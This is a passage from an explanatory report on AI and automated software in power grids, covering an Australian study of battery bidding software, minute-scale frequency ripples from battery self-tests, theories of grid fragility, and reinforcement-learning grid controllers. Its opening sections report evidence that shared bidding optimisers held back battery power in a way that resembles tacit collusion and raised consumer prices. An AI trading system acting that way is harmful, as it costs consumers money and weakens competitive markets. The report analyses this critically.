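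Eschenbaum applied this reasoning to 19 batteries, 12 on Autobidder and 7 on Mosaic, between 4 and 10 pm. The test moved 10%, 25% or 50% of the power offered just above the market price down to that price. An open-source copy of the operator's dispatch program then recalculated the market outcome for 46,677 such changes in energy offers. The copy reproduces real prices with a median error of A$0.05/MWh. Eschenbaum also estimated how much each battery would lose later by having less charge.

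The weight that best explained the offers was at least 0.75, and mostly 1, when a provider ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. Below 30%, the data were sufficient to detect an effect but showed no sign of one. Above 70%, a single owner usually had most of the provider's batteries, which left too few cases to test. These shares count only batteries, so a provider with 30% has a much smaller share of all available power.

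Eschenbaum checked the main innocent explanations for unsold power. One is that prices were hard to predict, but the effect was strongest in offers made within 15 minutes of dispatch, when forecasts are good. Because any battery that sells more lowers the price for everyone, Eschenbaum also replaced the batteries on the same software with 500 random groups of similar size on other software. None of these groups explained the behaviour as well. The method also gave a weight of about 1 for batteries with the same owner, as economists would expect.

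Hidden costs, such as extra wear or private contracts, are harder to rule out. Eschenbaum compares the hidden cost needed to explain the results with a benchmark of A$11/MWh, the most that the estimated value of stored energy changed when the calculation's technical settings were varied. For Tesla, the hidden cost would have to be A$16 and A$59 in two of the four market-share ranges, and no cost per megawatt-hour could explain the results in the other two. For Fluence, the four figures are A$8, A$11, A$15 and A$28. Eschenbaum concludes that the required cost is above the benchmark in every range, but Fluence's A$8 and A$11 are not. The evidence against Tesla's software is therefore stronger than the evidence against Fluence's.

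Giving weight to rivals' profits also reduces the test's measure of apparent mistakes by about 30% at best, so most of them remain unexplained. A provider's software might also misjudge what energy will be worth later in the evening, and the check on last-minute offers provides little evidence about that kind of error.

Fluence rejects the idea that bidding software colludes. It argues that the best-known examples in other industries involve programs that learn to set prices with few constraints, including by reinforcement learning, whereas Mosaic optimises within limits set by its customers. Fluence wrote this in March 2026, five months before Eschenbaum's paper, so its argument doesn't address the new evidence. The argument is also incomplete, because an ordinary optimiser would produce this result without learning to collude if it treated several customers' batteries as one portfolio.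 Eschenbaum did not have access to the code and can't say whether either product does this.

Fluence also points to several days of very high prices in June 2025, when traders restricted their software and many batteries' offers changed less often than usual. Eschenbaum excluded six days of extreme prices, four of them in that month. Both accounts could be right if traders restrict the software on days of extreme prices but not on ordinary evenings.

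### Higher prices, not blackouts

Eschenbaum estimates that the withheld power costs consumers A$5.5 million a year, of which A$3.1 million comes from Autobidder and A$2.4 million from Mosaic. To calculate this, Eschenbaum took the most profitable change each owner passed up, worked out how much it would have lowered the price, and multiplied that by the region's demand. The average price reduction was A$2.70/MWh.

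The true cost could be higher, because the calculation changes one battery's offers at a time, and several batteries selling more would lower the price further. The cost would also grow as batteries set the price more often. But it could also be lower, because the calculation assumes each owner makes the best choice in hindsight, which a real trader could not always do.

Either way, the cost is small compared with the likely benefit of the batteries. Prices fell by A$31.66/MWh in New South Wales and A$32.73/MWh in Queensland between 2024 and 2025, and RenewEconomy names the growth in battery capacity from 2.2 GW to 6.1 GW as one of the main reasons. A regulator that discouraged batteries to prevent this withholding would probably make electricity more expensive.

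The study measures market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, rather than the risk of a blackout. The withheld power is still on offer at a higher price, so the dispatch software could use it if a power station failed. Holding it back can also leave the batteries with more charge for later in the evening. The *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) from AEMO, the Australian market operator, does not include bidding software among its four priority risks, which are large new users such as data centres, the loss of heavy spinning machines, major failures of plants or lines, and voltage control.

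A shared error could be more dangerous than shared restraint. If a popular product predicted the evening peak for too early an hour, many batteries could be empty when they were needed most. In Texas and California, the operator's dispatch program would respond to the change in their offers by calling on other plants, so the first effect would be higher prices. Customers would lose power only if there weren't enough other plants or reserve.

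### Texas, California and Britain

The first question for the three grids is whether any provider is near the 30% threshold. The number of providers is a poor guide to this, since Australia had eleven and two of them ran most of the capacity. Berini's directory lists eleven companies offering bidding software in Texas, one of which planned to start in mid-2026, and eight in California.

Habitat Energy describes itself in the directory as the market leader in Texas, with more than 1,300 MW. This is roughly a tenth of the 14,100 MW of batteries Texas had in July 2025, well below the Australian threshold. But the figure comes from Habitat's own marketing, and Tesla gives no figure for Autobidder. Ascend Analytics claims more than 4,000 MW across all its markets but does not say how much of that is in Texas or California.

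Ownership figures don't reliably show who chooses a battery's offers, because the owner doesn't always do so. Modo Energy puts the energy company ENGIE's share of Texan battery capacity at 20%, but ENGIE's role varies between batteries. Tesla owns and optimises the 125 MW TE Smith battery, while ENGIE is the scheduling company that deals with ERCOT (Modo Energy, 2026). Batteries with different owners can share an optimiser or a scheduling company, and a large owner can use several.

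In Britain, Modo Energy's *Battery energy storage optimisers (in GB)* (2024) lists 25 companies. The news article *Tesla cements dominance in UK mega battery market* cites Modo Energy data showing that Tesla traded 16 of the country's 182 large battery projects. Those 16 earned £52 million in a year at an average of £91,364 per megawatt, which implies about 570 MW, or 8% of the British fleet. These figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, Tesla is more dominant in profits than in its share of capacity.

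Hardware is more concentrated. Modo Energy's *BESS suppliers in Great Britain* (2025) reports that Tesla and the Chinese manufacturer CATL supplied 40% of installed battery capacity. A fault in a manufacturer's built-in control software could affect all of its batteries, even if they use different bidding programs.

Market design also limits how far the Australian result applies elsewhere. Texas and California are the closest matches because their five-minute markets also pay all sellers at the same location the same price, so holding back one battery can raise the income of the others. The effect could also be very local. If a congested power line cuts off an area with only four batteries and two of them share software, the software provider could control half the battery capacity there, even with a small share across the state.

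California has enough battery capacity to affect electricity prices. Hu, Ludkovski and Zhang (2026), in *Modeling Stochastic Multi-Agent Interaction in Intraday Battery Energy Storage Dispatch*, report that batteries routinely supply 20% to 30% of the state's power during the evening peak. In their mathematical model, competing batteries narrow the gap between low and high prices and so reduce one another's profits. This gives owners a reason to coordinate, but the model doesn't show that they do.

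The British market is less similar. Batteries there earn money from the wholesale market, the Balancing Mechanism, frequency response and reserve, as Modo Energy's *Optimiser Hour* shows. In the Balancing Mechanism, NESO pays each unit the price it asked for, so when one battery holds back power, the others don't automatically receive more. Shared software could still raise prices in the other markets, but the effect might begin at a share other than 30%.

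The Australian study is a good reason to investigate the three grids, but it can't replace evidence from them. Market monitors could repeat it by asking battery owners which software and price forecasts they use. Eschenbaum had to compile this information from public sources, but a monitor with legal powers could require owners to report it.

### A ripple every minute

Bidding software works through a market, where an operator sees the offers and can respond. But other equipment draws power according to its own clock, and thousands of small devices can act at the same moment without anyone planning it.

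*Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale* (Hartmann, De Din et al., 2025) reports that the frequency of grids in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia has a small ripple that repeats exactly once a minute. In most of the grids, including the British one, the frequency drops at the start of each minute and then recovers, as it would if many devices briefly drew more power at that moment.

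Natural oscillations drift as the mix of generators changes, but the ripple kept the same timing for years, so something had to be following a clock. The ripple also appeared slightly earlier on local networks than on the main transmission network, which suggested that it came from customers' equipment. Factories were an unlikely source, because the ripple in continental Europe grew by 30% to 40% at the start of the Covid-19 lockdown in spring 2020, while industrial production fell.

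Hartmann and colleagues then looked for the one-minute pattern on a German research campus with more than 80 power meters. They found it only at transformers serving buildings with an uninterruptible power supply, a battery system that keeps computers running in a power cut. A building with a computing centre but no such battery did not show the pattern.

In one building, the researchers measured the current at the battery and saw a short spike every minute, which the manufacturer confirmed was a self-test. They traced the effect through two transformers to the campus's connection with the public network. There was further evidence from Mallorca, where the grid had no one-minute ripple in late 2019 but had one in 2025, after companies had installed large batteries in the Balearic Islands.

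This is strong evidence that battery self-tests contribute to the ripple, but it doesn't prove that they cause all of it. The team also found regular peaks in the power use of a smart baking oven, and hydroelectric turbines may amplify the pattern. Results from one campus also don't show how many backup batteries in Britain or the United States behave the same way.

The British ripple grew between 2014 and 2021, but apparently not because the devices were drawing more power. Hartmann and colleagues used NESO's estimates of inertia to convert the ripple in frequency into a swing in power. They assumed a smooth wave and ignored other effects that damp it:

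power swing = 4π × stored energy × frequency swing ÷ (normal frequency × 60 seconds)

The frequency moved more because inertia had fallen, not because the power swing had grown significantly. At NESO's minimum inertia of 120 gigavolt-ampere-seconds, a swing of only 5 MW would move the frequency by about 0.01 Hz in each direction. If the minimum fell to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds, the same swing would move it by almost 0.012 Hz.

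Such a ripple is harmless by itself because it is far smaller than the 0.2 Hz deviation that NESO allows in normal conditions, but it adds to every other disturbance. In the Nordic grid, where it regularly exceeds 0.01 Hz, it repeatedly triggers reserves that respond to even the smallest deviation.

The self-tests follow a fixed schedule and do not involve machine learning. The devices do not communicate with one another either. Many computers set their clocks by the same internet time service, so a task programmed to run at the start of each minute runs on all of them at once. Electricity trading has a similar effect in Europe. Power stations there change their output at the start of each trading period, which causes the frequency patterns that Hartmann and colleagues found at 15 and 60 minutes.

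### Random delays

Running the self-tests at different times would remedy the ripple. Suppose 10,000 backup batteries each draw an extra kilowatt for one second every minute. If they all do it in the same second, demand jumps by 10 MW. If each battery runs its test at a random second of the minute, about 167 will be testing at any moment, usually give or take about 25, and the total extra demand will be nearly constant at 0.17 MW.

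One manufacturer on the German campus already changes the timing of its tests each day, while tests in two other buildings always ran just after the start of the minute. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that random timing might work even better. It would have almost no downside, because batteries don't need to test themselves at the same second.

The same idea works for car chargers, which can cause much larger jumps. If a cheap electricity tariff starts at midnight and 100,000 cars begin charging at 7 kW, demand rises by 700 MW, half the largest sudden loss that NESO currently guards against. With NESO's minimum inertia and no response from other plants, the frequency would leave the normal operating band in about a second and a half. If each charger waited a random time of up to ten minutes, demand would rise by about 70 MW a minute, which other plants could follow easily. Drivers would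 lose at most ten minutes of cheap charging.

A delay spreads out the increase but doesn't reduce it, so after ten minutes the operator still needs enough generation to supply all 700 MW. Larger fleets need longer delays or different starting times for different customers. The British government forecasts 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand in 2030. If that much demand responded to the same price, it would still increase by about 1,000 MW a minute with a ten-minute delay.

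Some equipment has to act immediately, such as batteries that provide frequency response, which are useful because they all react at once. Data centres may also switch to backup power together when the voltage dips, and AEMO supports rules that would require them to stay connected through ordinary disturbances. Bidding software needs a different remedy, because two programs with the same forecast will offer to sell in the same hour even if one sends its offer a few seconds later.

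## Why an efficient system can be fragile: the theory

The jump in demand when 100,000 car chargers start together is easy to predict, and a random delay spreads it out. Failures that nobody has thought of are much harder to prepare for. Theorists have several explanations of why a system that works very well on ordinary days can be badly exposed to such failures. Most of their models are far simpler than a real grid and older than the present wave of AI, but they help to identify which uses of AI could be dangerous.

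### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argue that a system tuned to cope with expected disturbances becomes very sensitive to unexpected ones. Their main example is a model of a forest:

1. The forest is a square board, with 32 squares on each side. Each square holds a tree or is empty.
2. A spark lands on one square. Some squares are more likely to receive it than others, and the planner knows the probabilities.
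3. If the square is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads to the neighbouring trees, then to their neighbours, until it has burned every tree connected to the first.
4. The yield is the share of squares that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark could land.

With random planting, the yield rises until trees cover about 59% of the squares. Around that density, separate clumps join into one that spans the forest, and a single spark can destroy most of the forest. Carlson and Doyle reached yields above 90% by instead leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks, close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare.

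A smaller example shows the drawback. Suppose the forest is a single row of 1,200 trees, and 90% of sparks land in the western half, beside a road. The planner can build only seven firebreaks, which divide the row into eight plots. The best arrangement is six plots of 100 trees in the west and two of 300 in the east. The average fire then burns 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 = 120 trees, compared with 150 if all the plots were the same size.

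Then the road moves, and 90% of sparks land in the east. The average fire in the carefully planned forest now burns 280 trees, while the forest with equal plots still loses 150. Small mistakes also do more damage. If somebody plants a tree in the gap between the two eastern plots, one spark can burn 600 trees.

NESO's Dynamic Reserve Setting tool works a little like the planner, because it concentrates reserve in conditions where past forecasts were poor. In weather unlike any in its data, the grid could be short of reserve in the hours that looked safe. But NESO can change its reserve every day, while firebreaks take years to move. Carlson and Doyle's remedy is to accept fewer trees than the maximum in return for more protection. Grid operators already do something similar when they guard against the largest sudden loss of generation, however unlikely it looks that day.

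The forest is a poor model of a cascading blackout. A fire in one plot does not weaken the firebreaks around the others, but when a power line fails, its power moves at once to other lines, some of them far away, and can overload them. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) point out in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* that failures can therefore also spread between lines that are not neighbours.

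Researchers have tested the theory mainly against the sizes of past blackouts. The frequency of blackouts falls slowly with size, roughly following a power law. With an exponent of 1, for example, a blackout of at least ten times a given size is a tenth as likely as one of at least that size. Fires in the planned forest follow a similar pattern, because its largest plots are where sparks are rarest.

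Accounts differ on how well the theory fits real data. Stubna and Fowler applied it to North American blackouts by assuming that a blackout spreads in one dimension, like a fire along the row of trees. According to Dobson and colleagues, the model could fit both the power lost and the number of customers affected, but it fitted better once Stubna and Fowler allowed for some badly placed resources. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the original fit as close for power but not for customers.

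Manning, Carlson and Doyle report in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that one version of the theory agrees well with data on power cuts. But the theory is easy to fit, because its power-law exponent can be anything from a half to 2, depending on the version and on whether failures spread in one dimension or two.

Hartmann, Deng and colleagues also examined failures of individual power stations and lines, including Californian ones. They found that highly optimised tolerance may explain how long repairs take, since managers try to make good use of a limited number of repair crews. The timing of the failures looked more like that of a system near a critical point, as in the different theory that Dobson and colleagues apply to blackouts. Ódor, Papp and colleagues likewise consider highly optimised tolerance better suited to failures that don't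 cascade (*Improving power-grid systems via topological changes*, 2023).

The warning about unexpected disturbances doesn't depend on the power law, which Carlson and Doyle call the least important feature of their model. They also stress that the model doesn't realistically represent any specific system. The model gives operators a good reason to test their software on unfamiliar weather, but they can't use it to calculate the chance of a blackout.

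### Running closer to the limits

If better software leaves a grid with spare capacity, somebody will probably want to use it. Dobson and colleagues describe two opposing pressures that slowly change how heavily a grid is loaded. Loading rises as demand grows and companies try to get as much as possible out of the lines they have. It falls when blackouts prompt engineers to strengthen the equipment involved. Dobson and colleagues suggest that the grid settles near a critical point, the loading at which large cascades start to become much more likely.

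Their simplest model, CASCADE, has 1,000 identical components with random loads. Each component fails if its load exceeds its limit, and every failure adds a small load to all the others. A small initial disturbance may cause the first failures. The table shows what happens as the average load rises. The middle column is the number of components multiplied by the chance that the extra load pushes a given component over its limit.

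| Average load, as a share of the limit | Further failures caused by each failure, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 61% chance that nothing fails; large cascades are very unlikely |
| 80% | 1 | 37% chance that nothing fails; the chance of a cascade falls only slowly with its size |
| 90% | 2 | 14% chance that nothing fails; 80% chance that all 1,000 components fail |

The danger grows faster than the load. If each failure causes 0.5 more on average, a single failure leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. If each causes 0.9 more, the total is 10. An operator that moves from 60% to 70% loading and sees no harm could easily conclude that 80% is safe too.

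A more realistic model, OPA, includes power flows and dispatch. A line fails at random, and the program looks for a new dispatch that keeps everyone supplied. Lines that reach their limits may then fail too, and the program repeats the calculation until the failures stop. After each simulated day, demand grows slightly, and any lines involved in a blackout get more capacity. In one run, the average loading settled at about 70%, and the sizes of the simulated blackouts resembled those in North American records.

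Dobson and colleagues then used OPA to test the effect of better operation. They stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten lines had overloaded, as if operators had become better at dealing with small problems. Small failures became less common, as expected. In the long run, however, large ones became more common, because the grid had adjusted to a different balance between growth and upgrades. Similarly, when firefighters put out every small forest fire, undergrowth builds up and large fires become more likely.

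This result is the most relevant to AI in control rooms, because AI could be good at helping operators deal with small overloads. A drop in minor incidents might then be a misleading measure of safety. But the result depends on how engineers decide what to upgrade. In OPA, they strengthen lines only after a blackout. Real engineers also respond to near misses and simulated faults, although Dobson and colleagues think they respond less strongly to these. If the software records every overload it helps to resolve, and engineers act on those records, they can strengthen the grid before a blackout happens.

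The theory also assumes that people use the savings to run the grid closer to its limits. Part of the saving expected from Quartz Solar fits this assumption, because it would come from NESO holding less reserve. If the forecast is as good as NESO believes, a smaller reserve can be as safe as the old one. The risk is that NESO overestimates the improvement. Dobson and colleagues do not assume that running near a critical point is always wrong, since higher loading also has economic benefits.

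Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, explain blackout sizes without relying on a critical point. City sizes follow a power law, with a few cities far larger than the rest. When failures split a grid into separate parts, the part with the biggest city often can't produce enough power for it, and the shortage is roughly proportional to the city's size. In American data, the power-law exponents for city sizes and blackout sizes are very close.

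If Nesti and colleagues are right, running lines at lower loads would help less than it does in Dobson and colleagues' models. In Nesti and colleagues' formula, the chance of a blackout above a given size is proportional to the loading raised to the power of the city exponent, as long as the grid splits in the same places. With the exponent of 1.37 from their simulations, cutting the loading from 90% to 70% reduces that chance by about 29%. They suggest investing instead in local generation and storage, so that customers can get through a blackout.

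Their own simulations of the German grid only partly support their explanation. Between 90% and 98% of the blackouts involved only one split, as the explanation requires, but blackout sizes did not follow a power law, which they attribute to the network's small size (fewer than 600 nodes). In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020), Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues describe other studies in which nearly all blackouts are either very small or very large, and try to reconcile this pattern with the power law. We therefore can't tell from the sizes of past blackouts how much risk comes from higher loading.

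### Errors that many systems share

Common-mode failure occurs when several components fail together from a shared cause, such as a fault in software or data they all use. It can happen even when nobody runs the grid closer to its limits. The shared dependence is easy to miss because each component can work well when engineers test it alone.

Suppose N forecasting systems each have an error with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are always the same. The variance of the average error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

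σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term shrinks as the number of systems grows, because independent errors tend to cancel. The first term stays the same however many systems there are. To get the standard deviation of the total error, take the square root and multiply by N. With ten systems and σ = 100 MW, the results are:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total error | Number of independent systems with the same average error |
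|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 MW | 10 |
| 0.3 | 608 MW | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 954 MW | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.9, ten systems are hardly better than one. An operator that assumed the errors were independent and wanted enough reserve 99.7% of the time would hold 2.75 × 316 ≈ 870 MW. If the correlation were really 0.9 and the errors followed a bell curve, that reserve would be too small about 18% of the time.

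Ten different systems are not always safer than one shared system. Forecasts from rival companies may have highly correlated errors anyway, because they use the same weather models. A shared system may also be more accurate, by enough to outweigh the lack of diversity on ordinary days. If all ten regions used one model whose errors had a standard deviation of 30 MW and a correlation of 1 between regions, the standard deviation of the total error would be 300 MW, compared with about 316 MW for ten independent models with 100 MW each.

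A correlation measured on ordinary days may not reveal rare faults that two systems share. Suppose that a main forecasting system and its backup each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared data feed, both fail on about one day in 900. The backup is much less useful in the second case, even though it still fails on only 1% of days.

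The number of AI tools a grid has matters less than what they share. Australian batteries using the same bidding software changed their offers together even when they were in different regions, which suggests a common cause, though the changes were not necessarily mistakes. An operator that buys a second forecast from another company should also find out where both companies get their weather data and what happens if that source stops.

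### Many responses to one price

Programs that share only a price can also cause trouble if they all respond to it at once. Sorrentino, Tolić and colleagues (2013), in *Stability Analysis of a Model for the Market Dynamics of a Smart Grid*, study owners who trade stored energy. Each owner lowers its price when it holds more than its target amount and raises it when it holds less. Energy flows from the lower price to the higher one.

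Take two owners who both want 100 MWh. One has 120 and the other has 80, a gap of 40. In each round, the amount they trade is the gap multiplied by a number that describes how strongly they respond:

- With a response of 0.25, they trade 10 MWh and the gap shrinks to 20, then to 10.
- With a response of 0.9, they trade 36 MWh. The owner who had too much now has too little, and the gap is 32 in the other direction. It keeps reversing but gets smaller.
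- With a response of 1.1, they trade 44 MWh. The gap becomes 48 in the other direction, then 58, and keeps growing.

For two owners, the market is stable if the response is below 1. With more trading partners the limit is much lower, because all of an owner's partners react to its shortage. Sorrentino and colleagues simulated 1,000 owners, each linked to about 100 others, and found a limit of about 0.016. When they kept the number of links the same but gave a few owners far more of them than the rest, the limit fell to about 0.003. A response that is safe in a small trial could therefore destabilize a large market.

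AI could speed up these reactions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a hypothetical scenario in which trading programs follow one another. A forecast leads several programs to buy electricity, which raises the price. Programs that follow price trends then buy too, and news of the rise attracts more buyers, until the price collapses. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that mature trading programs would not follow prices indefinitely, but think even a short period of imitation could be harmful.

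These models leave out the dispatch program, which makes a big difference in Texas and California. Batteries there submit their offers in advance, so the program can find a price and a consistent set of outputs without repeated rounds of price and response. Errors in the offers can still make prices jump.

This calculation leaves out customers who respond to prices without making offers, as Texan cryptocurrency miners often do. Suppose the price is $120 per megawatt-hour when all the miners are running and $60 when none are, and every miner switches off above $100. They switch off, the price falls to $60, they all switch on again, and it returns to $120. If the prices at which they switch off were spread evenly between $30 and $150, the price would settle at $90 with half of them running.

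Different limits are therefore an easy way to protect against this kind of swing. Identical software could remove that protection if the supplier gave every customer the same default setting.

### The case for central coordination

Diversity also carries risks, because separate controllers can each make a sensible decision that is unsafe in combination. Suppose two controllers both have data showing 100 MW of spare capacity on a power line, and each arranges to send 80 MW through it. Together they overload the line by 60 MW. A central program that received both requests could limit the total to 100 MW. It could also account for the flows on every other line, which neither local controller could work out from its own measurements.

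Household appliances provide evidence for this. Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts*, discuss appliances that measure the grid's frequency and postpone tasks when it moves outside a set range. Postponing tasks reduces small and medium frequency swings but makes large ones more likely, because the tasks eventually have to run. Random delays don't fully solve the problem. When groups of appliances communicate and balance one another's actions, the large swings almost disappear.

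Carreras and colleagues also added coordinated control of demand to OPA, on an artificial network with 400 nodes. Devices postponed sudden increases in use when total demand was above one threshold and resumed when it fell below another. With moderate bursts of demand, blackouts were no more frequent than on a network without bursts, and the largest blackouts did not become more likely. With larger bursts, control still reduced the number of blackouts, but no longer to the level without bursts, and many moved to the night and early morning. So suppressing small problems doesn't have to cause bigger ones later, at least when customers can move their demand to hours when the grid has spare capacity.

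Simulations of the European grid also support coordination, because a planner who looks only at the two ends of a new line can't tell whether it will make cascades smaller. When Ódor and colleagues removed most of the lines between tightly connected areas, cascades grew. Adding lines between those areas cut the average cascade by about half when the grid was near the point where its generators start to fall out of step. In other conditions, the extra lines brought no benefit or made cascades larger.

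Larger connected grids can also have larger blackouts, and Fairley's *Time to Rightsize the Grid?* summarises work by Dobson, Newman and Carreras in which the damage from these can outweigh the benefits of sharing power over a larger area. Their argument is about how much of the network should be connected by wires, and one control centre can still coordinate several separate sections. Splitting up the software while leaving the wires connected would lose the overview of the whole grid without stopping cascades from spreading.

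Central coordination exposes the grid to mistakes in the central program. The usual protection is to coordinate plans centrally but leave the last defences to local equipment. A relay that disconnects a large user at 59.7 Hz measures the frequency itself, so it still operates if the central forecast is wrong or the control room's computers stop. AI in the central program is less dangerous as long as these devices stay independent of it. If the same AI also chose the relays' settings, one mistake could affect both the plan and the relays meant to protect the grid when the plan fails.

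### When a saving is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows how small an increase in risk could cancel the savings from AI. Suppose a tool saves £30 million a year, the figure NESO gives for Quartz Solar, and a major blackout would cost £3 billion. The break-even point is the saving divided by the cost of the blackout:

£30 million ÷ £3 billion = 0.01, or 1% a year

If the tool adds more than 1 percentage point to the annual chance of such a blackout, it loses money on average. If it adds 0.1 points, the expected loss is £3 million a year, which leaves £27 million of the saving. If the blackout costs £10 billion, the break-even point falls to 0.3 points. The £3 billion cost is only an illustration, and nothing suggests that Quartz Solar has added close to 1 point. A better forecast could equally reduce the chance of a blackout, and the tool would then be worth more than £30 million.

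It takes a long time to learn from experience whether a grid is fragile. A grid with a 1% chance of a blackout each year has a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one, and a grid with a 2% annual chance still has a 55% chance. Ruling out a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a blackout, far longer than any control room keeps the same software.

Combining the records of many grids gives more blackouts to count. Hines (2008) found that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. But national figures can't isolate the effect of one program in one control room.

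Estimates of the chance of large blackouts based on small ones depend heavily on the power law's exponent. The North American exponents that Dobson and colleagues list imply that a blackout at least 100 times as large is between a quarter and a hundredth as likely. The city exponent from Nesti and colleagues' simulations implies that it is about one 550th as likely. An uncertainty that large could easily move a tool across the break-even point.

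Engineers could try to add up the risk from individual faults instead, but there are too many combinations. Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues explain that realistic models have thousands or tens of thousands of components. With 10,000 components, there are about 50 million pairs of failures and 167 billion sets of three. Checking every set of three, at a thousandth of a second each, would take more than five years for a single pattern of supply and demand. Some faults also stay hidden until something else goes wrong, such as a relay that disconnects healthy equipment only when there is a fault nearby.

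Simulations can sample the combinations instead of checking them all. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues validated OPA on a 19,402-node model of the western North American grid, which includes California. Researchers could use a model like this to compare the risk of cascades at two levels of reserve. To include the risk from AI itself, they would also have to estimate how often a forecast or dispatch program fails badly, and whether its backup would fail at the same time.

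## Experiments with AI controllers and human operators

Measuring how often an AI controller fails requires letting it make decisions, and no system operator would start with a live grid. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated grids, where a blackout harms nobody. A few trials have involved real equipment or control room staff.

### Learning to reroute power

Dispatch software treats the layout of the network as fixed, but the best-known experiments with reinforcement learning involve changing it. Lines, generators and customers connect to a substation through metal bars called busbars. An operator can split a substation in two by moving some of the connections to a second busbar, which reroutes the power.

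In the earlier example of three towns, a power station at A sends 90 MW to C, and 60 MW of it flows along a direct line that can carry only 50 MW. Suppose the station has two generators of 45 MW each. If one feeds the direct line and the other feeds the path through B, each path carries 45 MW, and nobody has to pay for a more expensive plant at B. The drawback is that each generator now depends on a single path, so a fault on either path cuts off 45 MW.

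Rerouting power costs almost nothing, but there are a great many possible layouts. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) gives 55 for a substation with seven connections, and more than 65,000 for some substations in its larger test grids.

Like most researchers in this field, they use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. The learning program, called an agent, plays it like a game:

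1. The simulator gives the agent the state of the grid, including the load on each line, the output of each generator and the layout.
2. The agent chooses an action. It can do nothing, switch a line or rearrange one substation. Some versions also let it change the output of power stations.
3. The simulator works out the power flows five minutes later. A line that stays above its limit for more than two steps disconnects, and its power moves to other lines.
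4. The agent receives a reward, such as one point for each step the grid survives, and updates its estimate of how good the action was.
5. The run ends after a simulated month, or earlier if a customer or generator loses its connection.

Suppose the agent expects a certain layout to keep the grid running for another 50 steps. It takes one step, earns one point and reaches a state from which it expects only 20 more, which gives a new estimate of 1 + 20 = 21. If the agent moves its old estimate a tenth of the way towards the new one, it lowers it to 50 + 0.1 × (21 − 50) = 47.1. After very many such corrections, it has a rough value for each action in each kind of situation.

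The game leaves out the main task of balancing, which is keeping generation equal to demand. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that the simulator does this itself and also controls the voltage. An agent with a high score is good at preventing overloaded lines, which is only part of a control room's work.

### Rules and search in the competitions

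In 2019 RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to attract AI researchers to the problem. The first used a grid with 14 substations. In 2020 the organisers used grids with 36 and then 118 substations, and added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning. In 2021 they let agents raise an alarm when they needed a human operator's help.

Programs with little or no learning did well. According to van der Sar and colleagues, an expert system that simulated 200 possible actions came second on the largest grid in 2020. Whenever the grid was in danger, the runner-up in 2021 simulated 208 actions and chose the one that left the lowest load on the busiest line. In 2022, neither the second-placed nor the third-placed entry used learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but could not get better results with it.

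The 2022 winner combined learning with search, in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. In 2023 the top two entries used reinforcement learning to choose the grid's layout and conventional optimisation to set the output of power stations. Nearly all the learned agents also follow hand-written rules, such as doing nothing until a line nears its limit. The competitions are therefore better evidence for combining these methods than for handing a grid to a learned agent alone.

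### Fourteen substations and more

RL2Grid, co-written by staff of RTE and of NESO's predecessor, tests standard learning algorithms on grids of different sizes. The table shows the best result on each grid when agents could choose from the shortest list of layout changes. While every line was below 95% of its limit, one simple rule was to do nothing and the other was to restore the original layout.

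| Simulated grid | Share of a month survived, learning alone | With a simple rule added |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, with maintenance | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, with maintenance and random line failures | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, with maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, with maintenance, random line failures and batteries | 7% | 28% |

On the larger grids, the best agent kept the power on for little more than a week on average. Agents that changed the output of power stations, a task closer to dispatch, did not keep the power on for more than 25% of the month on any of these grids. Marchesini and colleagues limited each training run to two days of computing and did not test the specialised agents that win competitions, so reinforcement learning can do better than these figures. But a grid of 118 substations is much smaller than the 19,402-node model of the western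 North American grid.

Specialised agents do much better on the smallest grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (August 2026), Zetto, Schäfer and Huang reported an AlphaZero-style agent that kept a 14-substation grid operating for an average of 98.43% of a 28-day run. The best agent without search reached 91.8%. With no intervention the grid lasted for 10.5% of the run, and with a basic learning algorithm only 1.1%, so bad interventions can be much worse than none.

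When a line reaches 98% of its limit, the search-based agent simulates sequences of actions and looks for the one that keeps the grid running longest. Zetto and colleagues found that even a version without learned guidance for the search survived about 90% of the run. They suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may come more from search and knowledge of physics than from what the agent has learned. The agent did better with a simple reward of one point for each step survived than with more elaborate rewards that included efficiency or safety margins.

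An average of 98.43% means that about 3% of runs ended in a collapse, if the failed runs ended halfway through on average. That is about one collapse every two and a half years of continuous operation, which would be a terrible record for a national grid. But the test grid is unusually fragile and collapses within about three days if nobody intervenes, so the figure can't be converted into a risk for Britain or Texas.

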